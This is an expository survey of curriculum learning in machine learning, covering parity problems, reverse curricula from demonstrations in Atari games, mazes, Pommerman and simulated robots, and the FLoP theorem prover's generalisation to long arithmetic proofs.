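Linear regression is easy to learn in any order, so a curriculum can only change the speed. Parity is so hard for neural networks that a curriculum can determine whether training makes any progress in a realistic time. In a parity problem, each input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of these values, whose positions the learner has to discover. It is +1 if an even number of those k values are −1, and −1 otherwise.

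If each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, knowing only some of the hidden positions does not help. Even multiplying k − 1 of the k right values gives the correct answer exactly half the time, no better than guessing. Gradient training works by following small improvements, and there are almost none here, so the learner may have to search through the possible sets of positions. With a hundred positions, there are about 75 million possible sets of five and about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of twenty. Specialised algebraic methods solve the problem quickly, so the data contain enough information and the difficulty comes from gradient training.

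The problem is much easier when a string is nearly all +1. If a string contains a single −1, the answer is −1 exactly when the −1 is in one of the hidden positions. With a few more −1s, each hidden position still has a detectable effect on the answer. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) suggests treating the number of −1s as the length of an example, since multiplying by +1 changes nothing. Strings with few −1s then count as short problems.

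Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, proved that a network can learn a parity, the product of k of a string's d entries, with a two-stage curriculum. The network trains first on strings that are nearly all +1, then on balanced strings, where each entry is equally likely to be +1 or −1. For any even k, the computation required grows as a fixed power of d, whereas for gradient methods of limited precision that train only on balanced strings, the power grows in proportion to k. The fixed power is about 19 with a common measure of error, although a measure chosen to suit the proof reduces the computation to about d³k⁸.

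The curriculum also succeeded on a parity with 20 hidden positions among 100, taking 16,000 epochs, while a network trained only on balanced strings had learned nothing useful after 25,000. Throughout the first stage, the curriculum network did no better than guessing on balanced strings. It was learning which positions mattered, but its training data contained almost no strings with many −1s, so it had little practice combining those positions. Its error dropped quickly to zero once the second stage began.

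The network without a curriculum never saw an easy string, so the comparison can't separate the effect of order from the effect of having easy strings at all. Abbe and colleagues came closer to separating them by giving both networks the same pool of strings. In a small fraction ρ of these strings, nearly all values are +1, and the rest of the strings are balanced. One network trains on the easy strings first and then on samples from the whole pool, while the other samples the whole pool throughout. If ρ is below 1/d⁴ and k is at least 6, easy-first training needs about d updates, while the other network needs at least about d², ignoring constants and logarithms. For strings of 100 values, this is roughly 100 updates against 10,000. The lower bound of d² holds for a version of gradient descent with added noise, and the upper bound of d holds for a network that trains one layer at a time.

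The condition on ρ is so extreme that, for d = 100, fewer than one string in 100 million can be easy, and finding enough of them requires an enormous pool. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of ordering, because neither network uses the whole pool within its budget and the easy-first one uses far more of the easy strings. A stricter control would train a network on the same strings as the easy-first one, but in shuffled order. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but an experiment by Abbe and colleagues with five hidden positions among 100 suggests what would happen. When half of all the strings were easy, easy-first training took more updates than random order. The proven advantage may therefore come mainly from using many easy strings, and less from using them first.

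Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed targets that such a curriculum fails to teach. Each target depends on one hidden set of positions when a string has few +1s, and on a completely different set when it has more. Training on the first kind of string therefore teaches the network positions that are useless for the second. They proved that for any curriculum with a bounded number of stages, there is a target of this type that gradient training can't learn in a practical amount of time. They conjecture that a curriculum could succeed by changing the proportion of +1s gradually, so that the network trains on every kind of string. Prakash and Buvanesh's model, which was trained on look-ups and then had to search a graph, failed for a similar reason.

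### Reasoning problems with checkable answers

A language model that must choose correctly at every step of its reasoning faces similar odds to the cliff walker. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents this reasoning as a tree, in which an untrained model picks each branch with roughly equal probability. The paper analyses a curriculum that orders problems so that the required chain of reasoning gets longer, and a reverse curriculum that gives the model the opening of a correct solution and gradually shortens that opening. In both, the model only has to find a little more of the solution at each stage.

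Suppose that training directly on the full problem takes Cᴸ attempts, and that a curriculum divides the work into L stages of C attempts each, for a total of L × C. With C = 10 and L = 6, the curriculum takes 60 attempts instead of a million. The stages needn't be equally hard, but none can be nearly as hard as the whole problem, because that stage alone would take exponentially many attempts. Bu and colleagues proved that transformers can achieve this reduction on their tree problems, which include parity and a number game called Countdown. They did not show that collections of real problems are so evenly spaced in difficulty.

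*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its calculation. Each task is easier than the next by a constant factor, and the learner's allowed error on it is larger by a constant factor. These assumptions ensure that the early stages take little training. Anyone applying either result has to check that the available tasks get harder in such small steps.

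A curriculum can also be based on the learner's mistakes instead of going from easy to hard. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the learner attempts each problem, a checker marks the answer, and the training of a new model concentrates on the problems the learner got wrong. The method repeats this process and takes a vote among all the models. This is a form of boosting, an older technique for combining weak models into an accurate one.

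If a teacher provides a worked solution to every problem, the number of solutions the learner needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate. If the teacher provides solutions only to problems the learner got wrong, the number grows with log(1/ε). Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy then takes about 1.5 times as many solutions instead of ten times. The learner still has to try just as many problems, but most require only a check of the answer.

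When the model learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's solutions, the work required falls from about C/ε to C + 1/ε, ignoring a factor common to both, where ε is the target error rate and C measures how rare correct solutions are among the starting model's attempts. If C is 1,000 and the target error rate is 1%, the work falls from 100,000 to 1,100. None of this requires ranking the problems by difficulty. Part of the observed benefit of curricula that adapt to the learner may therefore come from skipping problems it can already solve rather than from easy-first order.

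However, the method still incurs C once, and C grows exponentially with the length of the solution. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce it by splitting long problems into short ones. The learner has to predict the final state of a machine that updates its state by the same rule for each of T inputs. If the starting model gets a short block of inputs right half the time, it would get 50 blocks in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The algorithm trains the model on single blocks, then runs it on one block after another, using the predicted final state of each block as the starting state of the next. The amount of training needed then depends on how rare correct solutions are for one block rather than for the whole problem.

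Errors accumulate when blocks are chained. If each of 100 blocks has an error rate of 0.25%, the whole chain can be wrong up to 25% of the time. Training on more short problems until they are accurate enough would cancel the saving, so the algorithm uses boosting to reduce the error with less training. It also needs two things that many real tasks lack: a current state that contains everything relevant about the past, and a checker that can grade that state at any point. Such a checker gives feedback on partial progress, so the reward is no longer sparse in the usual sense.

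### From reaching long problems to going beyond them

Most of these proofs concern how fast a model learns or what it can learn, not length generalisation. The reverse curriculum ends with training on the full task, the parity curriculum ends with balanced strings, and Rajaraman and colleagues take their short blocks from problems of the full length T. The cliff walk assumes that the learner treats every state separately, so a walker that has mastered 20 states has only an even chance of surviving the twenty-first. This assumption means the cliff walk can't be used to study generalisation to longer problems.

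*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) contains a result that does extend to longer solutions. The model is given the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and a starting point on one of them. It writes down one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and gets a reward if the starting point is on that chain. It can solve the problem by following the links forwards from the starting point.

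In this setting, a model that wanders at random finishes at the right end about half the time, so even hard problems produce plenty of rewards. But on a long chain, an untrained model will almost certainly jump to some distant point along the way. After that, it is equally likely to finish at either end, and the reward carries almost no information about whether the earlier steps were good. Near the end of a chain, a single step forward often decides the result, which is why easy problems provide a usable gradient.

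For a simplified transformer with one layer, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training succeeds if a fraction c of the starting points lie within some fixed distance of the end. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), the model steps forwards with probability at least 1 − ε from any point, including points further from the end than any in training. If every starting point is more than some fixed share of the chain's length away from the end, the model hardly changes even after a training time exponential in n. The theorem also assumes that the untrained model is already slightly biased towards stepping forwards. It further assumes that the training set contains no problems of intermediate length, though experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

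The result extends to longer solutions because the model starts out treating all points alike, so learning to step forwards near the end of a chain changes what it does everywhere. This is the opposite of the cliff walk's assumption. The input also stays the same length, because both chains always have n points and only the distance to the end varies. Small errors still add up, and a model that steps forwards with 99% probability completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

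Ran-Milo and colleagues tried the same idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. A model trained only on problems at difficulty level 15 scored 52.9% on new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised the score to 96.2%. With levels 1 to 10, the score was 91.6%, even though all the training problems were easier than the test problems. Each mixture included all its levels from the start, so these results support including easy problems but don't show that they should come first. Training on very simple problems alone did not carry over to the hard ones.

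## Games and mazes learned backwards from one demonstration

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a labyrinth of rooms, collecting keys and jewels while avoiding monsters and traps. The first reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player must go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen estimated that a program pressing buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) lists well-known learning algorithms that played for up to 22 billion frames without finishing the first of the game's three levels.

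A player who starts just before any part of the route can learn that part fairly easily, so the game suits a reverse curriculum. Salimans and Chen trained a program this way in 2018 from a single demonstration. Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues independently developed a similar method, *Backplay*, the same year.

### Moving the starting point back

Salimans and Chen were novices at the game, so they recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The 15-minute recording scores 71,500 points. Because they had the complete state of the game at every moment, they could start a game from any point in the recording.

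Training begins at a reset point near the end of the demonstration, with 1,024 copies of the game running at once under the same policy. Each copy starts at a random point in a short stretch just before the reset point. An episode counts as a success if the learner scores at least as many points from there as the demonstrator did. Once 20% of the episodes succeed, the reset point moves back a little. Training ends when the reset point reaches the beginning of the game. To learn to reach the first key, for example, the learner starts a single jump away from it, then halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and finally where the game normally begins.

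The network's choices depend partly on what it has just seen, but a learner that starts in the middle of a game has seen nothing yet. The program therefore fills the network's memory by replaying the part of the demonstration just before the starting point, then lets the learner take over. It leaves the replayed moves out of the training data, so the learner is rewarded only for its score, not for copying the demonstrator.

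With a 20% threshold, the learner moves on while it still fails up to four times out of five. This is acceptable because games that start from earlier points pass through the same stretch again. Salimans and Chen also tried moving the reset point on a fixed schedule, but found that for a game this hard, the timing had to depend on the learner's success.

In the cliff walk, a learner that takes the right step lands in a state it has already practised from. In Montezuma's Revenge, this almost never happens, because the learner's actions are partly random and it acts at a different rate from the recorded demonstration. It reaches states that only resemble the ones it has practised from, so the method works only if the policy generalizes between similar states.

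### A high score and a fragile policy

The trained program scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It mostly followed the demonstrator's route but picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after enough time, a feature Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. The best earlier score in their comparison was 41,098, by a program that imitated YouTube videos of the game.

This score is strong evidence that the method can get further in the game than others. The standard algorithms that Ecoffet and colleagues list scored 2,500 at most, and the best programs with an added reward for exploring averaged about 11,500. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Salimans and Chen did not train their program for as long from the game's normal start. Their one run used about 50 billion frames, which is at least 26 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second, and took two weeks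 on 128 graphics processors. It needed too much computation to repeat, so they could not tell how reliably the method works.

Small disturbances to its actions hurt the policy badly. The game normally responds to the same buttons in the same way every time. A common test makes the controls "sticky", with a 25% chance at every frame that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. The average score fell to about 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 when 1% of actions were random. Human players also do worse under such conditions, though Salimans and Chen thought the effect was smaller for them. A delay of up to 30 frames at the start did little harm, so the program was not just repeating a memorised sequence of button presses.

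The same method failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Salimans and Chen suspected that these games were harder to see, since they had trouble playing the games themselves on the program's low-resolution screen. They also struggled to set the amount of randomness in the policy. Too much causes the learner to make too many mistakes to match the demonstrator over a whole game, while too little stops it from discovering better moves. They found no settings that worked through the full curriculum for either game.

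### Mazes, where the order hardly mattered

*Backplay* moves the starting point on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the learner is doing. In the maze experiment, the learner started up to 3 steps from the goal for the first 350 rounds of training. The starting distance then increased every 350 rounds, first to 4–7 steps, then to 8–15, 16–31, and 32–63. From round 1,750, the learner always started at the beginning.

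Each of the 100 mazes had a 24-by-24 grid, 120 randomly placed walls and a demonstration at least 35 steps long. Reaching the goal earned one point, and each step subtracted 0.03. Some demonstrations followed the shortest path, while others were five or ten steps longer. The table shows how often each method, after 2,000 rounds, found a path within five steps of the shortest. "Uniform starts" are random starts anywhere along the demonstration. "Random walks from the goal" is the method of *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, which uses no demonstrations, so its columns differ only in the set of mazes.

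| Training method | Shortest-path demonstrations | Five steps longer | Ten steps longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse curriculum | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Uniform starts | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Random walks from the goal | 51% | 77% | 69% |
| Always starting at the beginning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is a cleaner test than Montezuma's Revenge of how far a method can get, because all the methods used the same learning algorithm. A learner that always started at the beginning had made almost no progress after 3,500 rounds.

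The order of the starts mattered much less. Uniform starts did nearly as well as the curriculum, and slightly better with demonstrations that were five steps too long. With shortest-path demonstrations, though, the curriculum solved most mazes by round 1,800, while uniform starts took until about round 3,000. The table partly hides this difference because it gives the best run for each rival method.

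Learners could also improve on their demonstrations. When the demonstrations were ten steps too long, learners trained with the reverse curriculum found the shortest path in 54% of mazes, compared with 31% when the demonstrations were already optimal. The higher rate was probably due to easier mazes rather than worse demonstrations. All the demonstrations were about equally long, so the mazes whose demonstrations included detours had shorter best paths.

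### Pommerman, where it was vital

In the game Pommerman, four players on an 11-by-11 grid try to blow one another up, and the last survivor wins. Each player begins behind walls and has to bomb its way out. Beginners often kill themselves with their own bombs, so learners that always started from the opening position tended to stop using bombs, which left them little chance of winning.

The learner played against three copies of a program that had won a Pommerman competition, and the same program supplied the demonstrations. A win scored +1 and any other result scored -1. With the reverse curriculum, the learner won at least 80% of its games on half of the 100 training maps. Another copy of the opponents' program would have won about 20%, since some games end in ties. Learners with uniform starts or standard training learned little or nothing. The curriculum also worked, though less consistently,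 when it followed the runner-up's moves instead of the winner's, so the demonstrator doesn't have to win.

Length is a likely reason why the agent needed ordered starting points in Pommerman but not in the mazes. A Pommerman game can last 800 steps, while the maze paths took a few dozen. In the calculation that accompanies *Backplay*'s theorem, uniform starts fall behind in proportion to the length. But Pommerman also has opponents and a strong early incentive not to use bombs, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of length.

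### Performance on new maps

None of the methods generalised to new mazes. In Pommerman, the learner with the reverse curriculum won 416 of 1,000 games on ten maps it had not trained on. It won roughly 80% to 85% on four of the maps, 38% to 52% on three, and 18% to 23% on the other three.

The exact win rates average 52.9%, so 100 games on each map would have given about 529 wins instead of 416. The highest rate, 85.3%, is also impossible in 100 games. *Backplay* gives no breakdown of games by map, but if its figures are correct, the learner must have played more often on the maps where it did badly. In that case, the 53% average is the better estimate for a typical new map. On the three worst maps, the learner did no better than a copy of its opponents would. The results for the training maps are also incomplete, because the listed counts cover only 66 of the 100.

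Resnick and colleagues thought the maze learners failed to generalise because they had trained on too few mazes. But the Pommerman learner also trained on 100 maps. The opponents' random choices may have helped, because they make every game on a map different, while a maze never changes. The new maps were not longer than the training maps, so neither experiment tests length generalisation.

### Copying, random starts and random walks

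A simpler way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Imitation learning trains the policy to choose the demonstrator's action in each state, so it needs a record of the actions as well as the states, but it does not need to start games in the middle. In the mazes, an imitating learner reproduced the demonstrations perfectly, but Resnick and colleagues could not get it to improve on them by adding rewards. They suspected that it had learned nothing about states off the demonstrated path. A learner with a reverse curriculum explores around the path and is rewarded only for results.

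*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) describes an earlier method that saved 100 moments from a person's play and began every training game at one of them, chosen uniformly at random. The trained program averaged 379 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play averaged 177, and 1,264 on Private Eye, where random play averaged −41. The test games also began at saved moments, though not the ones used in training, so these scores are not comparable with scores from the games' normal starts.

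Salimans and Chen found the backward order vital but gave no scores for a version without it. Their program also had about a thousand times as much training as Hosu and Rebedea's. The Pommerman comparison is better evidence that order can matter, because only the starting points differed.

The random-walk method needs no demonstration, only one example of the finished task. Narvekar and colleagues trace this older tradition to a method called learning from easy missions. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa and colleagues start from the finished state and make short series of random movements to find new starting points. They keep those from which the learner succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, then make more random movements from them. Training also includes some old starting points so that the learner doesn't forget them.

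In tests of the random-walk curriculum, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to slide a ring down a peg or insert a key and turn it. When training games started anywhere in the surrounding area, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from starts where the task was nearly done, such as with the ring already on the peg. With the curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts.

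The method assumes that actions can be undone, since it reaches the starting points by moving away from the goal. A robot can slide a ring off a peg, for example, but can't restore a broken plate. Random walks can also lead into parts of a maze that are irrelevant to the solution, which is probably why the method did worse than demonstrations there.

### Demonstrations found by a search program

Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the human demonstrator with a search program, Go-Explore. It keeps an archive of places it has reached in the game and repeatedly restores the game to one of them, makes random moves, and adds any new places to the archive. The resulting routes work only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. Go-Explore then uses Salimans and Chen's method to train a policy that can cope with variation.

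That method could be unreliable. Training from a single demonstration that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge succeeded only 40% of the time, while all five attempts succeeded with ten demonstrations at once. The policies averaged 43,763 points with sticky actions, compared with Salimans and Chen's 10,000. Go-Explore also used sticky actions during training, so the earlier program's fragility probably came partly from training without them.

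*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) also reports success on the two games where Salimans and Chen had failed. With ten demonstrations and sticky actions, a modified version of the method averaged 7,588 on Gravitar and 6,954 on Pitfall, both above the average human score.

In a well-controlled test from the same paper, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, with a reward only at the end. A standard algorithm found no reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each, and adding a bonus for exploring did not help even after two billion frames. Training backwards from Go-Explore's routes succeeded in 198 of 200 runs, each in under two billion frames.

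Montezuma's Revenge also comes close to testing length generalisation, because every level after the third is nearly a copy of it. In the 2019 experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the search program extra information, such as the player's position and keys, and it found routes to the end of level three. Policies trained on these routes completed 49.7 levels on average. With the time limit removed, one policy completed 1,441 levels before it ran out of lives. Salimans and Chen's demonstration stopped before the end of level three, so it didn't reach the point where the game starts to repeat.

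This is not a strict test, because the training games did not necessarily end where the demonstrations did. In the 2020 version, a game could continue for a while after the learner had matched the demonstration, which allowed some practice beyond it. Even so, repetition of the same structure is a much easier explanation for hundreds of extra levels than practice on each one.

### When demonstrations are very long

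*Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2019) tried a reverse curriculum in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where the learner follows written instructions. In one task, random moves reached the goal and earned a reward 26.5% of the time from one step away, but only 0.01% of the time from four steps away.

The curriculum used 1,000 demonstrations per task. Its first stage contained the states one step from the end of each demonstration, the second stage those two steps away, and so on. On three small tasks that involved unlocking a door, where demonstrations averaged 20 to 35 steps, ordinary training failed, while the curriculum reached 99% success. On three tasks with many rooms, where the longest demonstrations took about 200 steps, the curriculum was slower than ordinary training on two and failed on the third.

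Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the method stops working when demonstrations are very long. Average length can't be the whole explanation, since demonstrations averaged 35 steps in one successful task and 30 in one unsuccessful task. The longest demonstration may matter more, because it sets the number of stages. The learner had to reach a high success rate, 90% in one version, before moving to the next stage, so 200 stages could take a lot of training. But merging stages into groups of five or ten did not help much. Ordinary training could also solve all three large tasks, so there were none that only the curriculum could solve.

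*Backplay* supports the suspicion about the threshold. Resnick and colleagues found that waiting for a high success rate before moving the starting point worked but was too slow. Moving it too quickly was worse because it could make training fail.

Long demonstrations cause a different problem in Pitfall, where many rooms look alike but require different moves. A player has to remember which rooms it came through, and a learner that starts in the middle can't. Replaying the last few moments of the demonstration doesn't restore what happened many rooms earlier. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues could not train a policy from full-length routes of 18,000 moves, but they succeeded with routes of about 8,300. They thought the missing memory might explain the failure.

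One way to handle a long demonstration is to divide it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) splits each Atari demonstration into at most ten segments, at points where the player earns a reward, and moves the starting point backwards within each segment. The starting point can also move back past the beginning of its segment.

### Robots in simulation

The method has become much faster. *FlashRFCL* used one demonstration for each of 14 simulated robot tasks, such as stacking cubes, inserting a peg and having a humanoid put an apple in a bowl. Running many copies of each task in parallel, it reached nearly 100% success on average within an hour. None of the three other methods tested did this with one demonstration. *FlashRFCL* worked almost as well with only the states from the demonstration, without a record of the robot's actions.

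In the experiments, the reverse curriculum taught the robot to complete the task from the demonstration's starting position, but the robot still failed from most other positions. *FlashRFCL* therefore adds a second curriculum that starts with positions close to the demonstration's and gradually includes more distant ones.

Other recent systems vary the same design. *DiscoDemo* (2026) trains from 20 demonstrations at once, each with its own reset point. A reset point moves back when the robot succeeds in nine of its last ten attempts. When half the demonstrations are complete, training switches to the task's normal starts. *RMTL* (2026) starts the robot's gripper near the object and widens the range of starting positions over five levels, without using a recorded path to choose these positions.

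*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) challenges the need to put starting states in any order. Its program generates four kinds of starting state, with the gripper approaching the object, near it or holding it, or with the object almost in place, and samples from all of them throughout training. Without demonstrations, simulated robots learned long tasks this way, such as picking up a table leg, adjusting their grip and screwing it in. Running many simulations at once apparently made up for the inefficiency of random order. The results don't show that order is unnecessary when rewards are sparse, because the robot also got rewards for approaching the object and for moving it closer to its destination.

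Starting in the middle can also make difficulty hard to control. *Where It Breaks* (2026) describes training a vision-language model to play Pac-Man. Small changes in the restart position sometimes made the rest of the game much easier. The developers therefore used restarts only in the last stage of training, to practise moments shortly before the player had died.

### The need to reset

These curricula require restoring chosen states, which limits where they can be used. With a physical robot, somebody would have to put every object back in the right place, and some situations, such as a conversation with a person, can't be restored at all.

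Ecoffet and colleagues' use of resets started a debate about whether resets make the task unfairly easy. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that most robot training takes place in simulation, so it makes sense to use a simulator's advantages as long as the final policy can cope with real variation. Yin and colleagues took this approach, using their policies trained in simulation to train others that work from camera images, then running these on real robots without further training.

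When a state can't be restored, the learner can try to return to it through its own actions. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that does this with a policy trained to retrace earlier routes. Given the extra information about the player's position, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. This version replaces the backward curriculum rather than making it possible without resets, and each return takes moves that restoring the state in a simulator would save.

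## A theorem prover trained on one short proof

A theorem prover, a program that looks for proofs in formal logic, can easily restore an earlier state, which is hard for a robot. It replays the first steps of a stored proof and reaches exactly the same position every time. Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Finding Longer Proofs*, used this to build FLoP, a prover that learns by a reverse curriculum adapted from Salimans and Chen's method and *Backplay*. Their preprint opens with Skinner's example of a pupil who works out 9 × 7 instead of memorising it. Similarly, they wanted FLoP to learn a procedure on tiny sums and then carry it out on large ones.

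In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published a conference version under the same title. They had changed the time limits and some of the training problems, and several scores were much higher, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Proof as a game for one player

To prove a theorem, FLoP assumes the theorem is false and tries to derive a contradiction from that assumption and the axioms. It keeps a list of goals. On each move, it picks a rule that fits the current goal, which settles that goal but may open new ones. FLoP wins the game when no goals are left. The winning move earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns nothing.

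The arithmetic problems allow 24 different moves, though usually only a few fit the current goal. With just two choices per step, a 367-step proof would be one of about 10¹¹⁰ possible sequences. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018) that conventional provers of this type also try all shorter candidates before any longer one. Such a search has no realistic chance of finding a proof with hundreds of steps.

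The reverse curriculum avoids most of the search. If the stored proof has nine steps, FLoP first replays eight and lets its policy finish. It then replays one fewer step each time the policy's success rate passes a set threshold.

As in the Atari games, the policy doesn't have to follow the demonstration, so it can find other proofs and learn which moves lead to dead ends. If there is no stored proof, FLoP starts every attempt at the beginning until it finds one by chance, then runs the curriculum on that proof.

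### Arithmetic by counting up from zero

The test problems come from Robinson arithmetic, a small formal theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a symbol for zero and a function s that gives the next number, so 3 is written s(s(s(0))). Four of its rules define addition and multiplication:

- X + 0 = X
- X + s(Y) = s(X + Y)
- X · 0 = 0
- X · s(Y) = X · Y + X

Proving 1 · 1 = 1 takes four uses of the arithmetic rules. The last rule turns 1 · 1 into 1 · 0 + 1. The third turns 1 · 0 into 0, which leaves 0 + 1. The second turns that into s(0 + 0), and the first reduces it to s(0), which is 1. The shortest proof in FLoP's system takes nine steps because it also needs general rules about equality, for example to replace 1 · 0 with 0 inside a larger expression.

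Working out 5 · 12 in the same way takes 85 uses of the same four rules: 12 to unfold the multiplication, one to finish it, and 72 for the resulting twelve additions of 5. The problems therefore have the same structure, but the proofs soon become very long. Proving that ((8 + 5) · 8) · 5 = 520 takes more than 16,000 steps.

### From nine steps to hundreds

In the 2021 version, Zombori and colleagues trained FLoP on the single problem 1 · 1 = 1 and tested it on 1,800 sums and products of two numbers from 0 to 29. It solved them all, with proofs averaging 367 steps, about 40 times the length of the shortest proof of the training problem.

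They then trained it on 1 · 1 · 1 = 1, whose shortest proof takes 23 steps, and tested it on 1,000 random expressions with three operators, such as ((3 + 4) · 2) + 6 = 20. It solved 99%, with proofs averaging 2,082 steps, and ran out of time on the rest. A program that picked its moves at random solved 4% of the first set and 5% of the second.

The first test set includes the training problem and some easier ones, such as 5 + 0 = 5, but most of its problems need far longer proofs than any in training. Solving them requires length generalisation over a much greater range than Jelassi and colleagues' transformers managed in addition.

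FLoP did this without searching. It had up to 100 attempts at each problem and could not take back a move. On the first attempt it always made the move it rated highest, and on the other 99 it chose moves at random, favoring those it rated higher. A policy has to be nearly perfect to get through 2,000 steps this way. One that chose correctly 99.9% of the time and could never recover from a mistake would finish a 2,082-step proof about once in eight attempts.

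Such accuracy was possible partly because the proof engine carries out each step exactly and offers only valid moves. The policy only has to choose among them, whereas a transformer doing addition has to produce every digit itself. The choice is also simple for sums and products of two numbers. Zombori and colleagues note in the 2019 version that the prover can use a good fixed ranking of the moves and always make the highest-ranked one that fits. A ranking that works for 1 · 1 can also work for 29 · 29.

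For expressions with three operators, the policy's choice of rule also has to depend on the goal, because the rule that anything equals itself is usually useless but some goals require it. FLoP represents a goal mainly by the small groups of neighbouring symbols it contains, stored in a fixed-size list. These groups are probably similar in long and short proofs, which would help the policy recognise a familiar situation 1,000 steps into a proof.

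The 2019 version already reported 100% on the two-number problems after training on one proof, but only 71% on the three-operator problems. It limited each attempt to 60 seconds, and FLoP ran out of time on the longer proofs. The 2021 version allowed 1,000 seconds for the first attempt, which probably explains much of the rise to 99%.

### Other provers on the same problems

Vampire and E, two leading provers, rely on search strategies designed by people. Kaliszyk and colleagues' rlCoP plays the same one-player game as FLoP, but it tries out many continuations before choosing a move and learns from the results. In their tests on general mathematics, it solved over 40% more unseen problems than an unguided prover did with the same number of inference steps.

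The table gives the 2021 results. In the last column, both sides of the equation are expressions that need working out, as in ((3 + 4) · 2) + 6 = ((1 + 1) · 5) · 2.

| Prover | Two numbers | Three operators | Expressions on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLoP | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| rlCoP | 86% | 74% | 41% |
| Vampire | 60% | 40% | 34% |
| E, automatic mode | 60% | 39% | 28% |
| E, trying several strategies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
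| E, several strategies, equality renamed | 54% | 25% | 22% |

E solved every problem when it could try several strategies, because one of them uses each rule to replace the left side with the right. On these problems, that is ordinary calculation, in which E rewrites each expression until only a number is left and doesn't need to search. To remove this ability, Zombori and colleagues renamed the equals sign and supplied its properties as axioms, so that E no longer handled it as equality. E then did worse than in its simpler mode.

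They also tried writing the numbers in binary. This raises the number of possible moves from 24 to 40 but makes the proofs shorter. FLoP again learned from one proof per problem set, that of 3 · 3 = 9 for the first and (1 · 2 + 1) · 3 = 9 for the second, and solved every problem in both. E could no longer rely on rewriting alone and solved 81% of the first set and 62% of the second.

Some of the test conditions favored FLoP and others favored its competitors. rlCoP trained on the whole evaluation set, while FLoP trained on one or two problems. But E and Vampire had 60 seconds per problem, and FLoP's 100 attempts could add up to nearly two hours. The scores are therefore poor evidence that FLoP is the better prover for a given amount of computation, but better evidence that a learned policy can follow a proof to lengths that search doesn't reach.

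In the 2019 version, FLoP and rlCoP both solved 351 of the problems with expressions on both sides, and FLoP's proof was shorter in 298 of those cases. The length of FLoP's proofs was therefore not due to unnecessary steps.

A further test compared FLoP with plCoP, a close relative of rlCoP, after both had trained on the whole dataset. FLoP solved 99% of the three-operator problems when it made its highest-rated move each time, but 31% when a tree search chose its moves, because the search could not go deep enough.

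The result was different for a set of theorems about small systems of logic, where the proofs don't all repeat one pattern. With search, plCoP solved 47% of one group and 61% of another, but without search it solved only 5% of each. FLoP solved 19% and 27% without search, which was better than plCoP without search but worse than plCoP with it.

### Proofs that work only on the training problems

FLoP had most trouble with arithmetic when there were expressions on both sides. The reason is that many of these equations have a quick proof that is useless elsewhere. Consider

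(1 + 1) + (2 · 2) = (0 + 2) + 4.

One way to prove the equation is to work out both sides, which each come to 2 + 4, or 6. The other is to match the parts. Since 1 + 1 = 0 + 2 and 2 · 2 = 4, the two sums must be equal, and there is no need to add them up. The second proof is shorter, but working out both sides always succeeds, while matching parts fails on true equations like 3 + 4 = 5 + 2, where 3 is not 5 and 4 is not 2.

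The 2019 version shows that this shortcut can badly mislead a learner. Zombori and colleagues gave FLoP 810 training equations without proofs, all built from the numbers 0 and 1, and tested it on equations with numbers from 2 to 9. With so few different numbers in training, the parts of an equation often match. FLoP solved 47% of the test problems when it always started each problem from the beginning, and 3% when it used the reverse curriculum on the proofs it had found.

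Zombori and colleagues read the proofs to find out why. The reward scheme favoured short proofs, and whenever FLoP found a shorter proof of a problem, it replaced the stored proof with the new one. The curriculum then trained the policy on the stored proof, from the last step back to the first. The curriculum was better than plain exploration at finding and learning the shortest proofs, which were the ones that didn't generalise.

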